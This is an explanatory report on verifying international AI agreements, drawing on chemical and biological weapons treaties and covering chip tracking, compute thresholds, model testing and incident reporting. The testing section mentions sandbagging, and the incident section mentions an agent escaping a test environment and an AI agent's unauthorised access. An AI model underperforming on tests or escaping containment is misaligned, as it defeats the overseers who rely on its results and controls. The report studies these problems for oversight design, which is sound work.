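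Atoms for Peace may be the more useful example for countries without frontier AI. Countries joined the IAEA partly for the nuclear technology it offered, and Guterres's proposed fund for AI capacity could similarly give countries a reason to join an AI framework. But India's 1974 nuclear test shows the need for care in choosing what to share. Helping countries test foreign models would carry less risk than giving them the most capable ones.

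Baker recommended starting with an incomplete verification system that has the legal powers to close its gaps quickly once governments want to. The IAEA's safeguards expanded in roughly this way, from single reactors in the 1950s to all of a country's declared material in the 1970s and undeclared sites after 1997. But its members mostly extended its powers after a failure, and they took six years to do so after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program.

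## Why does the chemical weapons ban have inspectors when the biological weapons ban has none?

The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention each ban a type of weapon but let people use the same science for medicine and industry. The chemical treaty, which opened for signature in 1993, has an agency that carried out 200 industry inspections in 2025. The biological treaty, from 1972, has a support unit of about four people and no inspectors. Work on biological weapons is harder to recognise, so inspectors would be more likely to accuse the innocent. The United States also pushed for chemical weapons inspections but refused biological ones. Frontier AI shares features with both technologies, which matters most for proposals to ban AI-made biological weapons.

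### How the chemical inspections work

The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in April 1997 and has 193 parties. Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are outside it. Parties may not develop, make, hold or use chemical weapons, and had to destroy any they owned. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) explains that any chemical intended as a weapon counts as a chemical weapon, whether or not the treaty lists it.

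This broad definition still matters because it covers poisons the treaty does not list. In February 2026, five European governments concluded that someone had poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with one such poison, epibatidine, a toxin first found in a frog. The head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's agency in The Hague, replied that using any chemical to kill through its toxicity falls under the ban (*Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council*, 2026).

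The treaty's lists, called schedules, serve a different purpose. They determine what companies must report and which plants inspectors visit.

| Category | Typical chemicals | Main rule | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX and ricin, which have almost no other use | A country may hold at most one tonne in total, for research, medicine or protection | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | Plants declare amounts above 1 kg to 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | 49 |
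| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in making plastics | Plants declare production above 30 tonnes a year | 10 |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | Ordinary products of plants that could switch to weapons | Plants declare production above 200 tonnes a year, or 30 tonnes for some types | 130 |

Companies report to a national authority, which sends a declaration to the OPCW every year. The OPCW selects plants to visit. At a Schedule 2 plant, inspectors usually give 48 hours' notice and stay for up to four days. They compare the records with the equipment and stocks, and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. If they take samples, they can set their instruments to report only matches with a library of relevant chemicals, so the company's other products stay secret.

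The 200 inspections took place in 39 countries. Roughly 5,000 plants are open to inspection, so at this rate inspectors would visit the average plant once every 25 years. They visit the riskier ones much more often.

A government that suspects another of cheating can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in the other country, declared or not, and the accused government may not refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop a frivolous or abusive request, but only within 12 hours and by a three-quarters majority. The accused government may cover equipment or close off some rooms to protect unrelated secrets, provided it tries to answer the inspectors' questions in another way.

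Successive review conferences told the inspectorate to be ready for a challenge inspection, according to OPCW (2025), but no government is known to have requested one. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have done so after the April 2018 attack on Douma, instead of bombing Syrian sites a week later. Governments have reason to hold back, because they may have to reveal intelligence to justify the request, and a search that finds nothing would appear to clear the accused. They tend to prefer milder steps, such as the 2025 request by Benin, Chad and Mauritania, under the treaty, that Sudan explain allegations that it had used chemical weapons. The OPCW cannot open such a case on its own initiative.

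### Why chemical companies supported the treaty

Companies in countries outside the treaty lose customers. Parties may not trade Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals with non-parties, and may export Schedule 3 chemicals to them only with assurances about end use. In 1997, the American chemical industry's trade association estimated that its members could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the Senate refused to ratify. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, five days before it took effect.

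Chemical companies had other reasons to accept inspections. They didn't make their money from nerve gas and didn't want to be associated with it. They had also advised the negotiators for years, helped write the confidentiality rules, and hosted trial inspections, so they knew roughly what a visit would cost. Most small firms fall below the thresholds for inspection.

### Destroyed stockpiles and hidden weapons

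Eight countries declared chemical weapons stockpiles totalling 72,304 tonnes, and by July 2023 they had destroyed all of them. Russia and the United States had owned most of the weapons. The United States finished last, 11 years after an already extended deadline. The total excludes munitions that Japan abandoned in China during the Second World War. The OPCW reported that Japan had destroyed about 149,000 of the 174,000 declared items by the end of January 2026.

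This is a remarkable achievement, but it covers only what governments declared. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025) lists recent documented uses of chemical weapons in Iraq, Malaysia, Syria and Britain.

Syria is the worst case. It joined the treaty in 2013, under American and Russian pressure, to avert air strikes, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). Other countries helped destroy its declared stockpile in 2014, but the OPCW later blamed the Syrian government for two sarin attacks in 2017. Syria must have hidden some sarin or gone back to making it, as al-bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) pointed out.

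In 2017, Russia used its Security Council veto to end a UN inquiry into who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The following June, OPCW members voted 82 to 24 to let the agency name the attackers itself. Its investigators could not enter Syria until February 2025, two months after President Assad fell. Until then, they had to rely on evidence gathered outside government control. They have reported on seven incidents. In the latest report, from January 2026, they found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter dropped a gas cylinder on Kafr Zeita in 2016, injuring 35 people.

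The inspectors are still trying to establish what Syria had. By March 2026, they had settled only seven of 26 problems with its declaration, and more than 100 places may have been part of the programme. Even a cooperative government can't always help. In January, inspectors went to a base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders, but the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said they had reportedly ended up in a scrapyard. In August, however, the inspectors verified the destruction of 42 undeclared aerial bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

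Like the IAEA, the OPCW depends on governments for access. It also has no routine checks on riot-control agents such as tear gas, which police may use but armies may not use as a weapon of war. On three visits to Ukraine, it confirmed that samples from the front contained one such agent, CS. However, its members can add to its powers by vote and update its lists of chemicals. Within two years of the 2018 Novichok attack in Salisbury, they added that family of nerve agents to Schedule 1.

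### The biological ban and the Soviet programme

The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of biological weapons in war. The Biological Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1975, went further. Its parties may not develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins of types and in amounts that have no peaceful justification, or make weapons to deliver them. A laboratory may therefore keep anthrax to test a vaccine, but the treaty does not specify how much is too much.

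The negotiators of the biological weapons ban hardly expected to be able to check compliance. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, partly because it thought they had limited military use, and the Soviet Union opposed inspections on its territory. Governments could accept an unverified ban on a weapon that many generals did not want. They left chemical weapons for later because their armies took those more seriously.

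The Soviet Union was one of three countries entrusted with the treaty's official documents, and it greatly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing. Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people, did much of the work. In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak, but the treaty gave them no right to inspect the site. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

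The biological weapons treaty allows a party to complain to the Security Council. Russia tried this in October 2022, alleging that the United States was supporting military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

### The protocol that the United States rejected

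In 1995, the parties began negotiating a binding protocol to fill this gap, as Whitehair and Brugger recount. Countries would have declared their most relevant laboratories and factories and accepted visits to them, and any party could have asked for an investigation. Supporters wanted governments considering a weapons programme to be less sure they could keep it secret, though they did not expect inspectors to find every hidden programme.

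On 25 July 2001, the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft protocol. He said it would "not improve our ability to verify compliance" and would put national security and confidential business information at risk, according to Washington File's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001). *Proposed Biological Weapons Protocol Unfixable, U.S. Official Says* (Kellerhals, 2001) reports that the United States wanted to protect its defences against biological attack, its companies' secrets, and the groups in which countries coordinate their export controls. The United States also rejected further negotiations on such an agreement, and *United States Rejects Protocol* (Rissanen, 2001) called the two decisions a "double rejection".

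The American objections required opposite changes to the protocol. Inspectors would need wider access to catch more cheats, but wider access would expose more secrets. Both objections could be right, and if so, no redrafting would have satisfied the United States. But James Leonard, a former ambassador, told Congress that month that completing the protocol, despite its imperfections, would make the country more secure, as recorded in Mahley (2001), in *The Biological Weapons Convention*.

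The concern about biodefence was real, and it also explains some of the suspicion of American motives. In September 2001, The New York Times reported that American agencies had secretly built a small germ factory and a model of a Soviet germ bomb to study the threat. The government considered this work defensive and legal, but an inspector from another country might have disagreed.

The ban stayed in force. Mahley told reporters that its 143 parties were still bound by it without a protocol (Washington File, 2001). Nearly 190 states now belong. Each is supposed to report on its relevant laboratories and activities every year, but only about half do, and nobody checks the reports.

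### Negotiations in December 2026

In 2022, the parties set up a working group to strengthen the convention, with compliance and verification among its seven topics. Its final session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026. On the opening day, Guterres warned the delegates that AI was making it easier to obtain the means to develop biological weapons, and that the convention had no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026)).

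By the end of August, delegates had agreed formally or informally on 93.5% of a draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). But the group works by consensus, and if the whole report fails, no state has to stand by the parts it accepted. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions. The United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the text on verification, although President Trump had told the General Assembly in September 2025 that the country would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. Countries also disagree about export controls. Some want easier access to biological materials and equipment, while others insist on their right to refuse a sale, according to Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

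If the report passes, the convention should get a scientific advisory body and a system for helping poorer countries with biology. Another working group would discuss what verification might be possible. The parties will review the results at a conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

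### Explaining the difference

An army needs tonnes of a chemical weapon, and making that much takes large amounts of particular ingredients, equipment that resists corrosion, and somewhere to store the result. But a small sample of bacteria can grow into a dangerous quantity in a fermenter that could also make vaccines or animal feed, and the operator can clean the fermenter before inspectors arrive.

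After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors could go almost anywhere in Iraq, but Iraq admitted to an offensive biological programme only in July 1995. Its main factory, Al Hakam, had passed as an animal feed plant. Inspectors with such powers took four years to establish this, so the modest visits in the 2001 protocol would probably have missed a government determined to cheat.

Ambiguous evidence also produces false alarms. Suppose 10,000 sites in the world could make biological weapons and five of them do. If inspectors catch four of the five but also wrongly suspect 2% of the other sites, they will report four real violations and about 200 false ones, so only 2% of their reports will be correct. If chemical inspectors faced the same numbers but wrongly suspected only 0.1% of the other sites, they would raise about ten false alarms, and 29% of their reports would be correct. These figures are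 invented, but chemical inspectors do have this kind of advantage, because a nerve agent in a fertiliser plant has far fewer innocent explanations than anthrax in a veterinary laboratory.

Trade secrets are a weaker explanation, because chemical companies had them too and accepted inspections once the rules protected them. The American drug industry opposed routine visits, and it did have more to fear, because the valuable part of a product may be a living strain that someone could carry away on a swab. But inspectors could have worked without taking samples. Drug companies also had less to gain than chemical companies, because they faced no trade penalty if their government stayed out.

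American leadership made a large difference. In 1984, Vice-President George Bush presented a draft chemical treaty that allowed inspections at very short notice. In 1991, as president, he promised to destroy the whole American chemical stockpile. The United States and the Soviet Union each wanted inspectors to watch the other destroy its chemical weapons, but neither admitted to having a biological stockpile to destroy. In 2001, George W. Bush's administration ended the biological weapons talks. Some specialists think the talks would have stalled anyway, because several other governments wanted to weaken export controls and were holding out for concessions.

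The most important cause seems to be that biological weapons work is hard to recognise, which made the protocol easy to criticise and gave its opponents a respectable reason to refuse it. A government that valued deterring cheats more than catching them could still have accepted the 2001 draft, as Leonard did. If the United States had accepted it, the result would probably have been a weak inspectorate, which might have improved with practice.

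### Resolution 1540

Both conventions mainly cover what governments do. In April 2004, a few months after the exposure of A. Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network, the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540 to address terrorists and traffickers. The resolution requires all states, including those outside the two treaties, to pass laws against non-state groups acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control related materials and technology at home and at their borders.

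The resolution has been better at getting governments to report than at getting them to act. By 2022, 185 of the UN's 193 members had sent the resolution's committee at least one report on their laws. The committee can advise and help governments, but it has no inspectors and does not punish anyone.

The OPCW's records give a better idea of which countries have passed the necessary laws, because the chemical treaty requires many of the same ones as Resolution 1540. In November 2025, 131 of the treaty's parties had comprehensive legislation, and 62 had only part of it or none. About a third of the world's governments therefore probably still fall short of Resolution 1540 on chemical weapons alone, more than 20 years after it passed. Three countries had adopted full laws during the previous year: the Marshall Islands, the Philippines and Samoa. At that rate, the rest would need another two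 decades. Many of these countries are poor or small, with little chemical industry and few officials to draft technical laws. Help from the OPCW may do more for them than pressure would, but smugglers may seek out countries with these legal gaps.

### What this suggests for a ban on AI-made biological weapons

Frontier AI resembles chemistry during training and biology after it.

| Feature | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | Frontier AI |
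|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders can see | Large plants and tonnes of ingredients | Little that differs from ordinary laboratories | Large data centres during training; much less when someone copies or runs a model |
| Who can do the work | Governments and thousands of companies | Many laboratories | A few developers, but millions of users |
| What companies want to hide | Recipes and processes | Strains and research | Model parameters and training methods |
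| How clear a violation is | Often clear from a sample | Often ambiguous | Often ambiguous, since an answer about a virus may help a doctor or an attacker |
| What industry wanted | Inspections with protection for secrets | To avoid routine visits | Common tests, in the case of several leading developers |

If the ban that Amodei proposed to the Security Council only prohibited governments from using AI to develop biological weapons, it would repeat the Biological Weapons Convention and be just as hard to verify. A government running a secret weapons laboratory is unlikely to disclose what software it uses there.

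Requiring governments to make developers prevent such misuse would instead resemble Resolution 1540, which already covers related "technology" as well as materials. States could begin by adding the most dangerous models to their national control lists, without waiting for a treaty. Resolution 1540 has a poor record, but that matters less here because the laws of a handful of countries would cover most frontier developers. Open-weight models are the exception, because once anyone can download a dangerous model, people can misuse it from the countries with the weakest laws.

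A developer's precautions are also easier to check than a scientist's intentions. Independent testers could ask a model for help with the difficult steps in making a pathogen and see whether it gives any. They would have to keep the questions confidential, since a published list would show attackers which steps are difficult. Following the example of the OPCW's restricted instruments, the testers could report whether a model had exceeded an agreed limit without revealing its answers or the developer's methods.

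Even a good test would produce false alarms, and a model that refuses too much would hamper the scientists who develop vaccines. Negotiators could limit this damage by letting approved laboratories use fuller versions of a model, much as the chemical treaty lets countries keep small amounts of Schedule 1 chemicals for medicine and protection. They could also require companies that make DNA to order to screen their customers and the sequences they request. If a model's safeguards fail and an attacker obtains a design, the attacker may still need to buy the DNA, and the seller can refuse the order.

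## How could anyone check that AI rules are being kept?

Governments could already trace most AI chips to their owners, find most large data centres and pay whistleblowers to come forward. They can't yet confirm what a rival's data centre has computed without seeing secrets the rival would refuse to show. Several groups of researchers think a few years of serious work could solve much of this problem. But training a model of a given ability takes less computing power every year, so a project that fills a visible data centre today may fit into an ordinary-looking building in two years.

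Specialists call such checks verification, meaning the ways in which others can find out whether a state or company keeps an agreement. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) suggests that a trusted system of verification could be one of the most important ways to reduce the risks. Evidence could come from seven sources:

| Source | What inspectors see | What it proves | What it misses | Does it work today? |
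|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and locations | Factory output, sales records, chips' replies to timed signals | Who bought the chips and roughly where they are | Smuggled chips; what any chip is doing | Sales records do; location checks could soon |
| Large data centres and their power use | Buildings, cooling equipment, electricity use | That a large computing site exists | Small or hidden sites; whether the site trains AI | Mostly, above about 10 MW |
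| Training compute | Developers' figures, power meters, records of data traffic | The size of a declared training run | Undeclared runs; capable models that need little compute | Only as self-reporting |
| Independent tests | A model's answers and actions | That the model can do something dangerous | Abilities the testers fail to bring out | Yes, if the developer cooperates |
| Company records | Code, logs, bills, safety reports | What staff wrote down at the time | False entries and unrecorded work | Yes, where the law gives access |
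| Whistleblowers and interviews | Accounts and documents from staff | Sometimes a violation, more often a lead | Small, loyal or frightened teams | Yes, with uncertain results |
| Incident reports | Accounts of harm and near misses | That controls failed in a particular case | Incidents nobody noticed or reported | In a few places |

### Finding chips and data centres

Chips are the easiest part of AI to track. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements and examined the facility size at which each kind of check stops working. They think governments could follow new chips from the factory to a registered data centre, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced ones. Chips already sold are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips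 to a particular company, but hundreds of thousands or even millions have no known owner.

A sales record goes out of date when somebody resells or smuggles the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a way to check where a chip is now. A trusted computer sends the chip a coded message that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,500 km away, and several such computers can narrow down the area. Setting this up might cost less than $1 million over several years, and some chips already have suitable security features.

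Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. In one small trial, software examining satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below it. Ten megawatts is enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips. A site a tenth of that size is harder to identify because its chillers are like those on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

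Electricity records have a similar limit, and they don't distinguish AI from other uses such as cryptocurrency mining, which draws up to 500 MW at some American sites. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a government could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although the larger number would be difficult to conceal. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) investigates the possibility of placing chips on the seabed, where it is unclear how easily anyone could find them.

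### A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations

Suppose an agreement covers every training run of at least 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, or FLOP. The largest runs have probably passed this size already, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The number of chips a run needs is:

**Chips = total operations ÷ (useful operations per chip per second × seconds)**

If each chip does 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, it completes about 3.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> in 90 days. The run therefore needs about 32,000 chips. Each draws 1.4 kW, including its share of the cooling, so together they draw about 45 MW. A satellite would probably reveal a site using that much power.

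If better algorithms and training data cut the compute needed for the same capability to a third each year, then after two years the project would need only a ninth as much, or about 3,600 chips and 5 MW. That would be too small for satellites to find reliably.

The fall to a third each year is a round figure. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) lists a recently measured rate of 3.22 times a year, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.54 to 6.75. At that rate the project needs 3,100 chips after two years (700 to 13,600 across the interval). But the rate comes from the falling price of running open-weight models that reach a fixed score on a science test, adjusted for cheaper hardware. The rate for training may differ, and estimates of it vary widely.

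| Yearly fall in compute needed | Where the rate comes from | Chips after two years | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 times | Training of 231 language models, 2012–2023 | 4,400 | 6 MW |
| 3 times | Round figure | 3,600 | 5 MW |
| 3.22 times | Cost of running open-weight models | 3,100 | 4.3 MW |
| 10 times | A researcher's best guess for all training | 320 | 0.45 MW |
| 60 times | A high estimate for all training | 9 | 13 kW |

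Anson Ho's guess of 10 times, with a plausible range of 2 to 50, comes from Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress*. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also found a median of about 10, but from so little data that it calls its method quite unreliable. The highest figure is from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, and it is hard to believe this rate could last.

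Small projects, such as those with a few hundred chips, may also benefit less than these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains to two changes that help more as training runs get bigger.

### Why a fixed threshold decays

If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3.22 each year, a capability that needs 10<sup>26</sup> operations today will need about 9.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> in two years. That is less than a tenth of the limit in the example, and just under the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. A developer could then reproduce the dangerous model legally without telling anyone.

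The computation used in the largest training runs is growing about fivefold each year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). A fixed threshold will therefore cover more and more new models, many of them unremarkable by then. Some specialists have advised the EU to raise its threshold to 10<sup>26</sup> operations for this reason. This would save regulators work, but it would also exempt more models with the capabilities that first worried them.

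Lowering the threshold instead means monitoring many more data centres. The world has 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, according to a 2023 estimate that is probably too low. It has 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. In the example, the project falls below 10 MW after about 15 months if the power it needs falls by a factor of 3.22 each year, or after about eight months if it falls by a factor of 10.

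Experts also disagree about where limits should start. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a limit above which training would be illegal, and these limits range from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> operations. This thousandfold difference equals about six years of progress at a rate of 3.22 times a year.

The strictest of the four is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that fears superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) would ban training above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval and monitoring above 10<sup>22</sup>. Anyone with more than 16 H100 chips (16 cost about $500,000 in total in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The ban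 would rule out training a new model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025.

They would also restrict research that makes training more efficient, since otherwise the limits would soon stop working. This is the hardest part to check. Scher (2026) points out in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that about half the innovations behind two well-known models took less computing power than eight H100s provide, and he knows of no way to find every cluster that small. Inspectors could watch people instead, because perhaps only tens of thousands have the skills to advance frontier AI. But AI systems may soon do most of the research, and they are easy to copy and harder to find than people. Monitoring scientists would also be a lot to ask of any government that doesn't share MIRI's view of the danger.

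A less drastic answer is to review the compute threshold every year and combine it with tests of what models can do. Regulators would then use compute to decide which models to look at first, and a model trained with little compute could still come under the rules if it failed a test.

### Confirming what the chips did

Finding a data centre doesn't show what it was used for. The largest one known has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, and about 2% of that would be enough for the example run. An inspector whose estimate of the site's activity was off by 2% could miss the whole run. Nuclear inspectors face much the same problem when they measure plutonium in a large plant. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) goes through the nuclear agency's methods one by one to see how they might apply to AI.

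In 2025, two large studies examined how to do better. At the research institute RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, reviewed earlier work and interviewed 18 experts about projects that use thousands of chips for months. They propose six layers of checks:

- security features built into the chips;
- devices that record the data passing between chips;
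- sensors, such as power meters, that show how hard the chips are working;
- whistleblower programmes;
- interviews with staff;
- the work of national intelligence agencies.

They think each layer, once fully developed, could verify compliance by itself. Until then, a combination of weaker layers may be enough. If three checks each have a 30% chance of catching a cheat, and they fail independently, there is a 66% chance that at least one succeeds. That would be enough to deter cheating in the first race example above if the penalty were 2. But failures often have a common cause. A secret site with loyal staff might defeat all three checks, and the chance would then be much closer to 30%.

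*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Oxford, concludes that states could already verify some agreements, such as one to pool computing power for a shared project. They could verify rules about what data centres compute only after five years of serious effort. Even then, the study expects only limited verification of detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons. These conclusions rest on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers could spread training over many small sites with little loss, and that efficiency would improve quickly.

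### Access and secrecy

AI inspectors would face the same conflict as biological ones, because wide access could expose companies' models and military secrets, while narrow access could let cheats escape. Harack and colleagues propose a way for a computer to do the looking:

1. While a data centre is working, trusted hardware produces a short code from the data, software and model involved. The code reveals nothing about them, but any change to them would produce a different code.
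2. The owner later brings the originals to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and guard together.
3. Computers there confirm that the originals match the codes, and run agreed tests on them. The other side can include tests that it keeps secret.
4. Only the results leave the building.

The first step can use "confidential computing" features that some leading chips already have, or new devices attached to the network. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops the second option. Its method records all data entering and leaving a group of chips, but does not address chips that a state never declared.

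Each side would still have to trust the equipment. Nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, so China might suspect hidden functions in a monitoring chip designed in America, and the United States might suspect the same of a Chinese one. Simple devices made with older technology are easier to inspect. Ansari argues that the equipment need not be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves a trace, as it does with the IAEA's seals.

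Military data centres are the hardest case. Exempting them would make an agreement easier to sign, but a government could then do forbidden training in an exempt building. Harack and colleagues advise states to keep AI facilities away from other secret equipment, so that a later inspection would expose fewer secrets. Chinese and Western researchers have begun to work on these questions together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026) argues that verification could widen the range of risks on which the two countries can cooperate.

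### What tests can show

Evaluators can prove that a model is able to plan a cyberattack by getting it to do so. If they fail, the model may still have the ability, because they may have prompted it badly or given it too little time or the wrong tools. Harack and colleagues also discuss sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability during a test. Developers can distort the results by training a model on known test questions, which is a reason to keep some tests secret.

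Rare failures are difficult to catch even when nobody is cheating. Suppose a model does something seriously wrong once in 10,000 tasks. A tester who gives it 1,000 tasks has a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong, but customers who give it a million tasks a day will see about 100 failures daily. The May 2026 paper *Position* argues that tests of behaviour cannot verify the safety claims governments now want confirmed. That is a reason not to treat a passed test as proof of safety, but a failed test still gives a regulator something definite to act on.

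Evaluators also need to know that the model they tested is the one customers use. They could confirm this with codes like those in the Oxford scheme, but the codes could not show whether the test measured the right danger, which Baker and colleagues treat as a separate problem.

Independent testing is mostly voluntary for developers today. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release if developers let it. According to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, the White House said in early December 2026 that American developers had promised to hire an outside auditor to verify the safety of their models and to set minimum standards for oversight by 31 January. Such audits could give other governments evidence they now lack, if the auditors are allowed to share it and the companies don't control what the auditors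 publish.

### Records and insiders

A developer's own records can show things a test can't, such as whether managers knew of a danger before they released a model. Inspectors can compare these records with ones that somebody else keeps. Cloud companies, for example, already log which chips a customer used and for how long, for billing. If a developer reports one training run but its bills show enough chip time for two, inspectors have reason to question the report. A developer with its own data centre has no such bills to check.

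Scher's catalogue of 28 ways to verify limits on research includes several that rely on staff. Employees from different departments could regularly sign statements that no forbidden work is going on, and auditors could work permanently inside the main companies, as the inspectors the United States has stationed at its nuclear power plants since 1978 do. AI programs could also search a company's code and report only possible violations, but inspectors would have to check that nobody had tampered with the search.

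Relying on whistleblowers requires little technology. The US financial regulator pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could offer similar rewards to employees of private companies. Rewards would work less well for a secret government project, whose staff might fear prison more than they wanted money. Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

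### Designing an incident report

Incident reports help check whether safeguards work in practice. A reporting system needs a definition of what counts as an incident, a deadline, someone to receive the reports and a reason for people to be honest.

The definition of a reportable incident should depend on what happened, and the cause can be established later. OpenAI at first took the Hugging Face break-in for a security problem, so if the duty to report had covered only "loss of control", the company could in good faith have failed to report it in time. A rule that covered any unauthorised access by an AI agent would have applied from the first day. Near misses, such as an agent escaping from a test environment without doing damage, need their own rule.

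Deadlines for reporting incidents work best in two stages, because people who need a quick warning can't wait for a full investigation. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for a first report within two days of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, and allows up to 15 days for some other harms. California gives developers 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. An international system could use similar deadlines and add a duty to warn the affected country directly.

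Developers will report less if every report leads to a fine. American aviation dealt with this problem by having NASA, which doesn't punish pilots, collect confidential reports of mistakes. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though not for accidents or crimes. A reporting system for AI could do the same for near misses and leave companies liable for actual damage.

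The authority can also estimate how many incidents go unreported by collecting reports from victims as well as developers. Suppose developers report 40 incidents and victims report 30, with 20 reported by both. The authority then knows of 50 incidents. Developers reported two thirds of the incidents that victims reported, so if they reported the same share of all incidents, there were about 60, and ten went unreported. The true number is probably higher, because both groups are more likely to report conspicuous incidents.

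### Use after training

Checks on training lose much of their value once a dangerous model exists. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that a model that took 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train may run on a few. A government could promise to delete it, but others could hardly confirm that no copy remained, because the biggest open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Barnett therefore thinks it is far easier to prevent such a model from being trained than to control it afterwards.

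Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, found that the compute rules of the EU, Britain and the former Biden administration all ignore what a model gains after training, from extra computation on each problem or from better tools. In Ansari's example, a capability that would ordinarily take 10<sup>26</sup> training operations might take only 10<sup>24</sup> if the model uses more computation when people run it.

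Ansari examined 20 ways of checking or controlling models in use, and found that companies already have the basic technology for 15 of them. For example, a cloud provider can look for suspicious patterns of requests and close an account. These methods work against an ordinary customer when the provider cooperates, but none is adequate against a capable government that runs the model itself. The methods also intrude on privacy far more than checks on training do, because the provider has to look at what people ask.

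Open-weight models may have no provider to monitor, so the best time to check them is before the developer publishes the weights. Evaluators should remove the safeguards themselves and test the resulting versions, because some users will remove them too.

### What is ready and what will take years

States could start now with chip sales records, satellite images, cloud companies' bills, visits to declared data centres, whistleblower programmes and incident reports. These would support an agreement to report large training runs and test the resulting models. These methods would probably expose a big violation by a company in an open country, but could miss a careful one by a government.

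The next group of methods needs development but no new science. Timed location checks could be ready soon. Harack and colleagues think monitoring devices outside the chips might take as little as several months to design, build and install. However, the network version of their scheme still needs research, and nobody has yet built a neutral data centre that both sides trust.

Meters built into the chips would take longest. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them, and another four years before enough of the new chips are in use. If compute needs kept falling by a factor of 3.22 a year, the example run would need about 50 chips after five and a half years and three after eight. The meters would arrive too late to control the capability that run produces, but they could still help with the largest training runs of the time.

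## Why does the United States reject global governance of AI?

The American government objects mainly to who would make the rules. It holds that Americans should govern American AI, that they must not slow down in a race with China, and that the UN exaggerates the dangers. It still tests models and discusses AI with other governments, and it has delayed one company's release. Many company heads, legislators and voters want stronger rules than President Trump does, but a president who wanted a treaty would need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate.

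### From sponsor to opponent

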